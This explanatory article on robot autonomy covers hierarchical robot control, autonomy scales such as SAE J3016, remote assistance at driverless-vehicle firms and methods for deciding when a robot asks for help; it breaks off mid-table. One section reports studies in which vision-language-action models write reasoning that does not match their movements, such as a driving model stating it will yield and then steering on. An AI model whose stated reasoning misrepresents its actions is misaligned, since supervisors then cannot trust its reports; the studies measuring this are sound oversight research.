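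This division of work closely resembles the three-layer designs of the 1990s. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, proposes a general model at the top, callable skills (including VLAs) in the middle and a fast body controller at the bottom. The paper also proposes an event monitor that runs alongside all three, because the top model may be too slow to detect a person entering the workspace. The monitor can slow or stop the robot by fixed rules without waiting for the top model.

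In one of the paper's examples, a robot is reaching for a red cup when the user says they want the blue one. The monitor interrupts the top model, which cancels the grasp. Part of the old movement may still be running after that, so the software has to confirm that the arm has stopped and that the robot is in a suitable position before it sends the robot after the blue cup.

### What a person can read and correct

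These designs differ in what a person can examine. With a single network that writes no text, a person can check the input images and instruction and the output movements. Engineers can also save the numbers inside the network, but these don't include an explicit description of the robot's goal, such as picking up a cup.

In a robot that combines a slow reasoner with a fast action module, information passes from one to the other at a clear point, as a vector of numbers. An engineer can log the vector and train another program to predict failures from it, but a supervisor can't read it or change one entry to make the robot choose the blue cup.

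Developers often don't publish these internal numbers, so Kanwal and colleagues tried to predict failures from movements alone. They divided the space around a robot arm into small cubes and recorded which cubes the hand passed through in successful and failed attempts. In 96,000 simulated attempts to pick things up, their best score ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An engineer can use the method to find where in the workspace failures tend to happen, but not what the robot was trying to do there.

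In a hierarchy, a person can read the subtask. If the log contains "pick up the red cup" when the user asked for the blue one, the mistake probably happened in the upper model. If the subtask was correct but the robot took the wrong cup, the lower model or the hardware is the likelier cause. A person can also correct a subtask in ordinary language, and Hi Robot accepts such corrections while running. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm that displays its whole plan before it moves. In one demonstration, the user asked it to swap the order of two actions, and it produced a new plan before carrying anything out.

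A person who reads the subtask learns only roughly what the robot will do, because one subtask covers several seconds of movement. "Pick up the cup" does not specify how hard the gripper will squeeze or how close the elbow will pass to somebody's face. The lower model determines those details, and they are as hard to read as in any other VLA.

Some VLAs write out their reasoning at a finer level. Before moving, Gemini Robotics 1.5 produced its next step and notes such as "left arm moves forward". Its developers argue that people can use such notes to predict what the robot will do, which should make the robot safer. The notes also improved the robot's performance on multi-step tasks. But notes can improve performance without accurately explaining why the robot moved, and a supervisor who relies on them needs them to be accurate.

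### Does the stated reasoning match the movement?

A robot's movements often do not follow the plan its model has written. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to write a plan before acting, and tested it on simulated household tasks. On familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that did not follow them. In one example from unfamiliar conditions, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

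The remedy uses the randomness in the policy. The VLA proposes several different movements for the same written step, a simulator predicts the result of each, and another model picks the one that best matches the text. This raised success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks, and the method beat earlier ones by up to 15 per cent on new combinations of tasks. The robot in these experiments was simulated, so the predictions could be very accurate. A robot in a real kitchen would need another way to predict what each movement would do.

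*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in models for self-driving cars. It calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its path. Suppose a model writes that it will change lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If the reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane once the tree is gone.

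Each model in the study described the scene, justified a manoeuvre, named it and then planned a path. The researchers had another AI model judge whether these parts agreed, after checking its judgements against those of four people. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the named manoeuvre followed from the justification in 95 per cent of the starting model's responses, but the planned path matched the justification in only 43 per cent. Somebody who read only the text would often have been wrong about where the car was going.

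Further training to plan accurate paths raised the figure from 43 to 59 per cent. Training that also rewarded agreement between the parts raised it to 71 per cent, but made the planned paths about 4 per cent less accurate than path training alone did.

The researchers also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The written reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5, a leading driving model, responded appropriately about 17 per cent of the time, and its planned path did so about 15 per cent of the time. Both responded appropriately, for matching reasons, only 4.6 per cent of the time. In the cyclist scene, the model's written reasoning was to yield, but it then steered without slowing down. Another model's reasoning was to slow down, but it planned to speed up.

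The model trained for agreement did better, succeeding in 7.6 per cent of the 66 scenes, but that is only about five successes against three. None of the models had trained on generated images, which may partly explain the low scores. The 20,000 ordinary scenes are much stronger evidence that text and movement can fail to match.

Agreement would not prove that the reasoning caused the movement either. A model could choose its path in some other way and write a matching explanation. A better test would be to change the written manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right" and check whether the path changes too. Foutter and colleagues describe this test but consider it generally impractical to train models on it directly. Until a developer has run the test on a given robot, the robot's written reasoning is best treated as a useful clue about the decision. The same applies to commercial claims,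 such as Google DeepMind's claim on its *Gemini Robotics 2* product page that the VLA can explain its approach while it acts.

### Small changes to the scene

A high benchmark score can also mislead people about what a VLA has learned. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, tests models in scenes much like those they trained on, and several models now score above 97 per cent. Kadam and Parsa review two studies that changed the scenes slightly. In one, OpenVLA (a freely available model) and π0 fell from above 90 per cent to zero when the researchers moved the objects a little. π0.5 did better, but kept only 38 per cent on one group of tasks. In the other study, a different camera angle or starting position cut success from about 95 per cent to under 30 per cent.

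These models had apparently learned movements that worked for particular layouts rather than how to find a cup and pick it up wherever it stood. The second study also found that many models largely ignored the instruction, so a person who tries to correct a robot by talking to it may not change what it does.

Newer models are less brittle. DoNews (2026), in *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略*, reported in November that NEO-VLA, from Nanyang Technological University and two partners, scored 95.3 per cent on LIBERO and 89.7 per cent on the version with altered scenes. When the team trained it further on robot movements alone, it lost its ability to understand text and succeeded in only 10.7 per cent of attempts on another benchmark with randomised scenes. Adding questions about images and language to that training raised its success rate to 69.4 per cent.

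## What does the decide stage add to autonomy, and can autonomy be measured?

The simplest decide stage only reacts. The warehouse cart brakes when it detects a person less than 3 m away, regardless of its load or how uncertain the detection is. A more capable decide stage compares several actions, allows for the chance that its estimate is wrong and changes its plan when the situation changes. Many people mean these abilities when they call a robot autonomous, but most scales of autonomy measure how little a person does while the robot runs.

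### Choosing when the robot is unsure

Suppose the cart's software puts the chance that a person is ahead at 2 per cent. The designer has given a collision a cost of 1,000 and a stop a cost of 5, for the lost time. (These figures are invented too.) Assume that the cart will hit anyone who is there if it continues, and that stopping always prevents this. The expected cost of an action is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

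continue: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

stop: 5

The cart should stop, even though it is 98 per cent sure that nobody is there, because a 2 per cent chance that somebody is there is above the threshold for stopping. Stopping has the lower expected loss whenever that chance times 1,000 is more than 5, so the threshold is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5 per cent.

With only two actions and fixed costs, the cart gains nothing by doing this calculation itself. An engineer could work out the 0.5 per cent in the office and write a rule to stop above it, and the cart would behave in exactly the same way. The calculation becomes useful when there are more options or the costs vary. Suppose the cart can also slow down, which costs 1 and halves the chance of a collision:

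| Chance of a person | Continue | Slow down | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | **1** | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.6% | 6 | **4** | 5 |
| 2% | 20 | 11 | **5** |

Slowing down now has the lowest expected penalty between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent. If the cart is carrying open tubs of paint and stopping has a penalty of 50, these thresholds change again. To write all this as rules, an engineer would need a separate rule for every combination of load, speed and option.

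A new reading can also reverse the choice. Say the detector misses 5 per cent of people and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of empty aisles, and its next sweep finds nobody. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person is there falls from 2 per cent to:

(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.11 per cent

The cart should now drive on. This assumes the two sweeps are independent, but misses tend to repeat, so the true chance is probably higher than 0.11 per cent.

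A robot can compare plans in the same way. A cart that has stopped behind a worker can wait or take a detour through another aisle, which adds 40 seconds. If people usually move off within 15 seconds, the cart should wait at first. But after a minute, the worker is probably unloading a shelf, so the detour looks better. The cart might even change its subgoal and deliver a different box first. A person still sets the overall goal of getting the boxes to the packing station.

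The costs assigned to each outcome also affect the decision. If the designer had set the cost of a collision at 100 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 5 per cent and the cart would drive on at 2 per cent. It matters who chooses the figure, because the warehouse owner pays for the stops while the worker in the aisle suffers the collision. When a policy is trained on demonstrations, the demonstrators' caution has a similar effect.

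### Four scales

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects, and how this changes with the degree of automation. In the version of their ten levels that researchers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer then offers all the options (2), a few (3) or one (4). At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without asking, and informs the person always (7), only if asked (8) or only if it decides to (9). At level 10 it ignores the person.

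The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks because, if the person is away, the machine does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. The steps from 7 to 9 change only what the person is told afterwards. The levels are therefore ordered, but the distances between their numbers mean little, and an average of two levels would mean nothing.

The scale also focuses on choosing and carrying out an action, and leaves out most of the sensing. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead divided the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The first two make up the sense stage, and the others match the decide and act stages. A drone that finds warm bodies in its camera images but leaves the pilot to choose where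 to fly has a high level for analysis and a low one for decisions. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, since automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers adapt the idea to robots that assist people at home or at work. They ask what the task is, which parts of it the robot should do and to what extent it can do them. Their ten levels run from manual teleoperation to full autonomy, and for each they list whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. In assisted teleoperation, for example, a person steers, but the robot detects obstacles and steers around them.

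They describe the borders between levels as blurred, and the order is also open to question. This 2012 report ranks a robot that plans for itself under a person's continuous watch at level 8, and one that receives a high-level goal and then works alone at level 9. In their 2014 journal article, the same researchers reverse the two. It is not obvious whether being watched or being given a goal reduces a robot's autonomy more.

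Beer and colleagues also discuss measuring autonomy as a percentage, and their example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows how much the result depends on how the task is defined. The Roomba vacuums a flat floor by itself but cannot do stairs. It is only partly autonomous if the task also includes picking things up off the floor, cleaning the filters and emptying the bin. If the robot vacuums for 54 minutes and its owner spends 6 minutes on those three jobs, it is 90 per cent autonomous by time. Beer and colleagues suggest the share of subtasks completed as an alternative measure, which gives 25 per cent because the robot does one of the four. They also warn that the time between interventions depends on factors such as how far the user trusts the robot and how fast it moves.

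The scale that most people have come across is the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering organisation that writes vehicle standards, defines six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016:

| Level | SAE's name | What the person has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drive |
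| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drive, while the car handles either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Supervise constantly, while the car handles both |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Be ready to take over when the car requests it |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Nothing, within the conditions the system was designed for |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Nothing, wherever a person could drive |

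The 2021 revision of SAE's levels of driving automation, published jointly with ISO, clarified the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 (SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021). At Level 3, the user may get at least a few seconds to prepare before driving (Inside Autonomous Vehicles, *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*), while at Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to take over.

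A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. It describes the role the design gives each party, even if they don't perform it. Under J3016, a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver and is still supposed to be watching.

J3016 leaves out emergency braking because it is momentary and doesn't change the driver's role. A car at Level 0, which means no driving automation, may therefore detect a pedestrian, work out that a collision is likely and brake by itself. This is the same kind of choice that the cart made at 2 per cent.

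### Three machines, stage by stage

Three machines illustrate the problem with measuring autonomy with a single number: a basic bomb-disposal robot that a technician drives from a distance, a driverless taxi and a factory arm that welds the same seam all day.

| | Bomb-disposal robot | Driverless taxi | Factory arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sense | Cameras send pictures, and the technician interprets them | Software locates the taxi and everything around it | Sensors measure the arm's own joints |
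| Decide | The technician, moment by moment | Software chooses the route, speed and gaps in traffic | An engineer, months earlier |
| Act | Motors follow the controls | Software steers and brakes | Motors follow a stored path |
| Human input while running | Constant | A destination, and advice if the taxi gets stuck | None |

Defining autonomy as running without human input would rank the factory arm first, ahead of the taxi, which few people would accept. Beer and colleagues remark that many robots in use, such as industrial ones, have been little more than automated machines. The arm needs no human input because an engineer has already made every choice and somebody keeps the car bodies arriving in the same position. If one arrives 5 cm to the left, an arm with no other sensors welds in the wrong place.

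The bomb-disposal robot comes last on that measure, although its decisions are arguably the most sophisticated of the three because a trained technician makes them on the spot. A person also makes the arm's decisions, but does so in advance and so cannot take account of what is in front of the machine, as the technician can.

Of the three, only the taxi has software that chooses between actions in situations nobody specified in advance. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports in December that a fully driverless service has recently started on the Las Vegas Strip and that robotaxi fleets are growing on three continents. People still make some of the taxi's decisions. The passenger picks the destination and the company picks the service area. When the taxi meets something it can't handle, a distant employee may give it information or advice. J3016 calls this remote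 assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which the distant person steers and brakes.

### The case against levels

The US Department of Defense paid for many studies of levels of autonomy, but its own advisers, the Defense Science Board, told it to abandon the levels. The Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) argues that levels direct attention to the computer rather than to how well the computer and its operator work together. A vehicle can also operate at several levels at once, in a mixture that changes between take-off and landing, so giving it one level for a whole mission is misleading. For example, a drone may hold its course by itself while a person interprets the video and chooses what to look at next.

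The board thinks military planners misread Sheridan's scale. He had offered a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment, and they treated its levels as a series of goals for developers. Programmes then aimed for the functions needed to reach the next level rather than for a capability that somebody wanted. According to the board, this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps. The board may well be right, but its evidence comes from observing military programmes, and it also blames their problems on the rush to get equipment into two wars, so it is hard to tell how much harm the levels did.

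Instead of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed examining a design in three ways: which people each function serves, from vehicle operator to mission commander; how the division of work changes during the mission; and which trade-offs the designer has made. One trade-off is between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer fits the situation, as with the cart waiting behind the worker. The framework gives designers a list of choices to justify, but it doesn't produce a score for autonomy.

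Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, object to a single scale for a different reason. They reviewed 500 research papers and found that 238 used "autonomous" only as a label. Of the 235 that stated or implied a definition, 178 meant that no operator was involved while the robot ran. Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy and distinguish it from five other forms:

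- Intentional autonomy is how far the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally.
- Shared autonomy is how far robot and operator are both involved.
- Non-deterministic autonomy is how far the robot's behaviour is left open before it starts.
- Cognitive autonomy covers reasoning and choosing.
- Physical autonomy covers freedom of movement and energy supply.

Kim and colleagues give persuasive examples against percentage scales, which assume that if the person does 90 per cent of the work, the robot does 10. A swarm of drones can do a great deal itself and still keep its operator busy. A robot that wanders at random needs no operator and pursues no goal. In their own scheme, the factory arm has high operational autonomy and very low non-deterministic autonomy.

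The distinction might also explain why one study found that people trusted a robot more when it was more autonomous, while another found that they trusted it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first study varied how much a person intervened and the second varied how capable the robot's mind seemed. Their categories have weaknesses, though. Only three papers used the intentional sense and four the physical one. Kim and colleagues also admit that they don't know how to measure non-deterministic autonomy, though they mention counting the "if" statements in the code as one option.

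Human-factors researchers have also questioned whether levels predict how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that predictions from such models may not match what people do in complex real systems, and that studies should move from artificial tasks to real workplace problems.

### Why levels survive

People who buy or regulate machines need short answers. Someone choosing a car wants to know whether they must watch the road, and the line between Levels 2 and 3 marks that difference. *SAE Updates J3016 Automated Driving Graphic* (SAE International, 2019) describes SAE's simplified chart of the levels for consumers, which uses two colours to separate features that need human supervision from those that don't. A regulator can attach a duty to a category far more easily than to a profile with a dozen entries. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade publication, reported at the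 time that the US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles.

*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) adds that the levels first gave engineers a common vocabulary and that later versions put more emphasis on the people involved. SAE published this defence of its own standard, so the paper is not a neutral source, but the history answers part of the Defense Science Board's complaint. J3016 defines its levels by the human's role, which shows that levels do not have to ignore the human.

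The two sides are mostly talking about different uses of levels. The board was advising machine designers, and they need to know who does each part of the work. Levels are useful for explaining a user's job, but they are a poor measure of a machine's capability, because a taxi that can manage six quiet streets and one that can manage a whole city may both be at Level 4. Particular aspects of autonomy can be measured for a stated task, such as the number of times a person intervenes per hour or the share of subtasks a robot finishes, but there is no good way to combine these measurements into a total.

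### Do robots decide at all?

The Defense Science Board describes decisions that people delegate to a computer, which they could not do if designers had already settled everything. Some people nevertheless object to the idea of a decide stage because they think a robot only carries out its designers' decisions. The board comes close to this view when it writes that an unmanned vehicle's independence is "fixed by the designers". It argues, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, that a program can do only what its information, computing time and algorithms allow.

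Kim and colleagues consider a stronger objection, that perhaps no robot has goals of its own because people build robots and robots act on human inputs. They reply that a grounded child still has some autonomy, because the child can think and set goals within the limits. The comparison is loose, since the child had wishes before the parents stepped in, while the cart has only the cost function its designer gave it. A better reply starts from their point that if autonomy required being the cause of oneself, arguably nobody would be autonomous, since every event has earlier causes. So the fact that someone else shaped a robot isn't enough to show that it doesn't decide.

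An engineer chose every movement of the factory arm, so "carrying out" is the right description. The cart's designer chose the options and the costs, but nobody chose whether the cart would stop in aisle 7 at three minutes past two. To find out, the designer would have to run the same calculation on the same readings.

The cart decides because its action depends on a comparison. If the cost of a stop rises from 5 to 50, it drives on at 2 per cent. The robot that wanders at random makes no such comparison, so it is unpredictable without deciding. According to the board, engineers first applied the word autonomy to the fly-ball governor on a steam engine. The governor's weights swing outwards and close the valve as the engine speeds up, but it never compares closing the valve with an alternative.

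There is no sharp line between the two. The cart with two actions and fixed costs would behave identically if it followed a rule to stop above 0.5 per cent, and in that case the comparing took place in an office. What the decide stage adds is the ability to do the comparing later, with information the designer didn't have. Much of the dispute is then about the word. People who deny that robots decide usually mean that robots do not choose what to care about, which is true of the cart. People who say that robots do decide mean that they select an action on the spot, which is also true of the cart. (Neither answer settles who is to blame for a bad choice.)

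Some researchers apply a stricter test of autonomy and ask whether a robot can disregard a human command. Kim and colleagues call this a particularly important decision-making ability, but found only one paper in their review that used it. Even this ability is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems, because a Mars rover that blocks a dangerous command is following a rule its engineers wrote for that purpose.

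Learned models make it harder to defend the view that a robot only carries out people's decisions. When Gemini Robotics 1.5 chose a rain jacket for the London suitcase, the user had supplied the goal and the developers had trained the model, but neither had listed a rain jacket as an option.

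## At which points can a person enter the loop?

The designer who put a figure on a collision entered the cart's loop before the cart ever moved. Other people enter while a robot is running, for example by answering a question or pressing a stop button, and an investigator enters afterwards by reading the log. What these people see and what they can change varies a great deal:

| Entry point | What the person sees | What the person can change | What stays with the machine |
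| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting goals and limits beforehand | Maps and test results, but not the actual scene | The task, the costs, and where and how fast the robot may go | Every choice within those limits |
| Answering a question | The part of the scene that the robot asks about | One item in the robot's estimate of its surroundings | What to do about it |
| Choosing or approving a plan | A proposed plan and some of the scene | Which plan the robot follows | Steering, speed and timing, and often the right to refuse |
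| Vetoing | An action that the robot has announced | Whether the action goes ahead | The action itself, if the person does nothing |
| Taking direct control | Live pictures, or the scene itself | Steering and speed, or the movements of an arm | Motor control, and sometimes a speed limit |
| Stopping the machine | Sometimes only that something is wrong | Whether the robot keeps moving | How and where it comes to rest |
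| Reviewing afterwards | Logs and recordings | The software and rules for next time | Nothing, since the event is over |

Driverless vehicles have most of these entry points. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) what their remote staff do. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, compares their answers. The companies' letters contain more detail, although the companies had an obvious interest in making the human role sound small.

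Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, is fairly typical. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that its staff can give a truck information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

### Setting limits and answering questions

People set a taxi's service area and top speed in advance, without seeing the conditions it will meet on the street. These limits apply to every vehicle at once and work when nobody is watching, but they can be too strict for a particular situation. Waymo's cars, for instance, have traditionally kept off private driveways. In an example from Waymo (2024), a car on a blocked, narrow street had to make way for a truck, and a remote employee guided it to make more room, apparently by using a driveway.

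At roadworks with an odd arrangement of cones, a Waymo car may ask an employee which lane the cones are meant to close. The employee only corrects the car's picture of the road, and the car plans its own path. But the correction can effectively determine what the car does. If there are two lanes and the employee marks the left one as closed, the car will go right.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is believable when the vehicle can detect the danger itself. Waymo's letter describes a video in which a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Cars often ask for help because they are unsure of the answer, though Waymo says its cars also ask for extra context when they could confidently proceed. A car that is unsure has no firm answer to check the reply against, so the assurance is weaker for whatever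 it asked about. One Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote employee gave it wrong information.

### Choosing, approving and vetoing plans

Motional's vehicles stop when they meet something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, and send remote staff a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An employee can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. At May Mobility, staff suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Zoox's staff can see what the vehicle detects and its planned actions. At all three companies, the software does the steering and braking, checks the situation again when it carries out the plan, and can reject the plan.

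Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, thinks this understates the human role. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. Waymo's terminology is more defensible, because J3016 distinguishes advice from remote driving. But Koopman has a point, because somebody who suggests a path around a parked lorry is making a choice that a driver would normally make, although the car still works out when to go and how fast.

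With a veto, unlike an approval, the action goes ahead if the person does nothing, so somebody has to be paying attention. The letters hardly mention vetoes, since most of the staff are not watching for mistakes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's employees answer requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. Tesla's staff work through a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. In these fleets, vetoes are mostly made by the machine, which can reject a person's input.

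### Taking direct control and stopping

Of the seven companies, Tesla gives its remote staff the most power. According to Tesla's letter, they can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it. The car's software has to grant them access and then limits them to 10 mph (4.5 metres per second). Tesla says this lets it move a car from a bad position without waiting for somebody to arrive. The letter is slightly inconsistent about when staff can take over, since in one answer the car must be going no faster than 2 mph and in another it must be stationary.

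Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a similar tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. The employee decides that the car should move but cannot steer it freely. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

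Direct control gives a person the most influence over a robot's movements, but it also requires them to see the most, which raises privacy concerns in a home. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. For chores that NEO had not learned, an owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would operate it remotely, looking through its cameras. Owners could put parts of the home off limits. The owner therefore enters the loop before the movements begin, by setting limits and approving the session, and the employee enters during the session, by controlling the robot. 1X also planned to use these sessions to train NEO so that it would need fewer of them.

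Stopping a robot requires less understanding than any other intervention. Somebody who sees an arm swing towards a colleague can stop it without knowing why it moved. But the machine or its designer still has to decide how to carry out the stop. The warehouse cart can simply brake, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, and a taxi that brakes to a halt in the fast lane creates a new hazard. Driverless vehicles therefore aim for a minimal risk condition, a stable state that usually involves pulling over and stopping. At Motional, a remote employee can direct a vehicle to stop, but the software chooses how to do it safely. After a collision, Waymo's staff receive an alert to confirm what happened, and the car is designed to pull over whether or not they reply.

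### Reviewing afterwards

A reviewer has time to think and can replay the event. They can't change what happened, but their corrections can reach the whole fleet. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training its staff. Motional can train its vehicles on plans that its staff have reviewed, so one employee's choice at a blocked pick-up point may influence many later decisions.

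To judge an employee's decision fairly, a reviewer needs to know what the employee could see at the time. Most of the letters are vague about this. Aurora begins recording as soon as an employee opens its assistance tool and links the recording to that person. May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to its staff but records their screens, which may be more useful for this purpose. A log of only the advice and the vehicle's response would not show whether the employee overlooked a cyclist or could not see one.

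### How often people step in

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff intervene. His office argues that frequent intervention would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public needs the figures to judge the risks.

Waymo replied that the number of requests is not a good measure of its cars' performance, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an employee answers. That is a fair objection to a raw count, which would also treat a check on whether a passenger has left the car the same as a suggested path. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would avoid most of the problem, and Waymo also declined to provide it, calling it a trade secret. May Mobility objected that companies do not count sessions in a standard way, which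 is a good reason to create a shared definition.

Motional came closest to answering. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 per cent. The drop is probably a sign of progress, but the percentages don't show how many interactions there were. If the total had grown more than fifteenfold, staff would be helping with more obstacles than before.

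### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, lawyers and military planners often reduce these roles to three labels. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they can watch and veto, and out of the loop if they have no part while the robot runs. Approving a plan fits "in", while vetoing fits "on", as does stopping the robot if somebody is watching. Setting limits and reviewing happen while the person is out of the loop. Answering a question doesn't clearly fit any label, because the person approves nothing but may settle the outcome. Remote driving also fits poorly, because the driver produces the movements and has nothing to approve.

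The labels can mislead even where they seem to fit, partly because they suggest a fixed arrangement, while a taxi may go through several in a minute. Zoox says in its letter that its staff are not "in the loop" until the vehicle sends them a request. Before that, a Zoox employee is closer to being on the loop, since the company says the team monitors its fleet. After the request, the vehicle still doesn't have to follow the employee's guidance.

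"In the loop" can also suggest much more control than a person has, because it implies that nothing happens without them. A Waymo car keeps driving itself while it waits for an employee's answer, usually no longer needs it by the time the answer comes, and can disregard it. Someone "out of the loop" can still have influence. The engineer who chose the cost of a collision has more influence over the cart than a supervisor who watches it without touching anything.

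A robot also has more than one loop. A person who must approve each of a household robot's subtasks is in the loop for "pick up the cup" but not for the movements that the learned policy then chooses. A rule that requires "a human in the loop" means little unless it specifies which loop, what the person will see and what happens if they don't respond.

### Supervisory, shared and adjustable control

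Researchers use the term supervisory control when a person gives instructions to a computer that runs its own loop through its own sensors and motors. Sheridan, who helped to develop the idea in the 1960s, later listed the supervisor's jobs as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning from the results. The warehouse manager who sends out carts and deals with the ones that get stuck is a supervisor in this sense. So are the taxi companies' remote employees, although most do little monitoring.

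In shared control, the person and the machine contribute to the same movement at the same time. One simple method is to blend their commands:

command = α × human + (1 − α) × machine

Here α is the person's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.5, and a technician steers a bomb-disposal robot 30 degrees left while its software steers 10 degrees left. The robot turns 20 degrees left, which may be a reasonable compromise. But if there is a post straight ahead, the technician might steer 20 degrees left to avoid it while the software steers 20 degrees right. The average is zero, so the robot drives into the post, although either command alone would have avoided it.

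A designer can avoid this by having the software work out which side the technician wants and help on that side, or by letting the technician steer freely until a collision is close. Assisted teleoperation, from Beer and colleagues' scale, is one example. Shared control can make an operator's job much easier, but it makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the operator or the software caused a movement. A reviewer would need a log of the operator's command, the software's command and the blend of the two.

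With adjustable autonomy, which some researchers call variable autonomy, the division of work changes while the robot runs. The technician might drive the bomb-disposal robot by hand near the device and let it find its own way back. Depending on the design, the person, the robot or either one may make the switch. The robot might do so if it loses the radio signal, for instance. Tesla's arrangement needs both, because the employee takes over only after the software grants access. That protects against an employee seizing control at a bad moment, but a fault in the software could also keep out the person trying to correct it.

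### How a robot can know when to ask

Most remote assistance begins with a request from the machine, so it helps only if the machine recognises that it needs help. Decision theory offers a starting point. Take the cart that puts the chance of a person ahead at 2 per cent, for which continuing has an expected cost of 20 and stopping a cost of 5. Suppose it can also send a picture to a supervisor, at a cost of 2 for the delay and the supervisor's time, and that the supervisor is always right. The cart then has to stop only if somebody is there:

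ask: 2 + 0.02 × 5 = 2.1

Asking is clearly the best choice, and with these figures it remains the best of the three whenever the chance that a person is present is between about 0.2 and 60 per cent. Below that range the cart might as well continue, and above it the cart should stop without asking. But if the supervisor overlooks one person in twenty, the upper limit falls from 60 to about 5.5 per cent, because a mistaken all-clear does so much harm. A robot should therefore ask a fallible supervisor less often and stop without asking more often.

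The calculation assumes that the 2 per cent is accurate. Learned models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers, and when that happens the robot doesn't ask a person for help.

In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person for help. The model lists several possible next steps, plus "none of these", and gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

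The cut-off comes from a technique called conformal prediction. The developer first runs the model on example tasks for which people have marked the right option, and notes the probability that the model gave to that option each time. Suppose there are nine examples, with these (invented) results in descending order:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15

The developer wants the right option to survive the cut at least 80 per cent of the time. The method adds one to the number of examples and multiplies by the target, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The cut-off is the eighth figure in the list, 0.30. (If the result is not a whole number, the method rounds it up.)

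This works because a new task of the same kind, ranked with the nine examples, is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It lands in the top eight 80 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, the right option is at or above the cut-off. For a target of 90 per cent, the highest that nine examples can support, the cut-off is the ninth figure, 0.15.

Here is how the robot that fetches a cup would respond to three requests:

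| Request | Red cup | Blue cup | None of these | Target 80% | Target 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bring the red cup" | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Fetches red | Fetches red |
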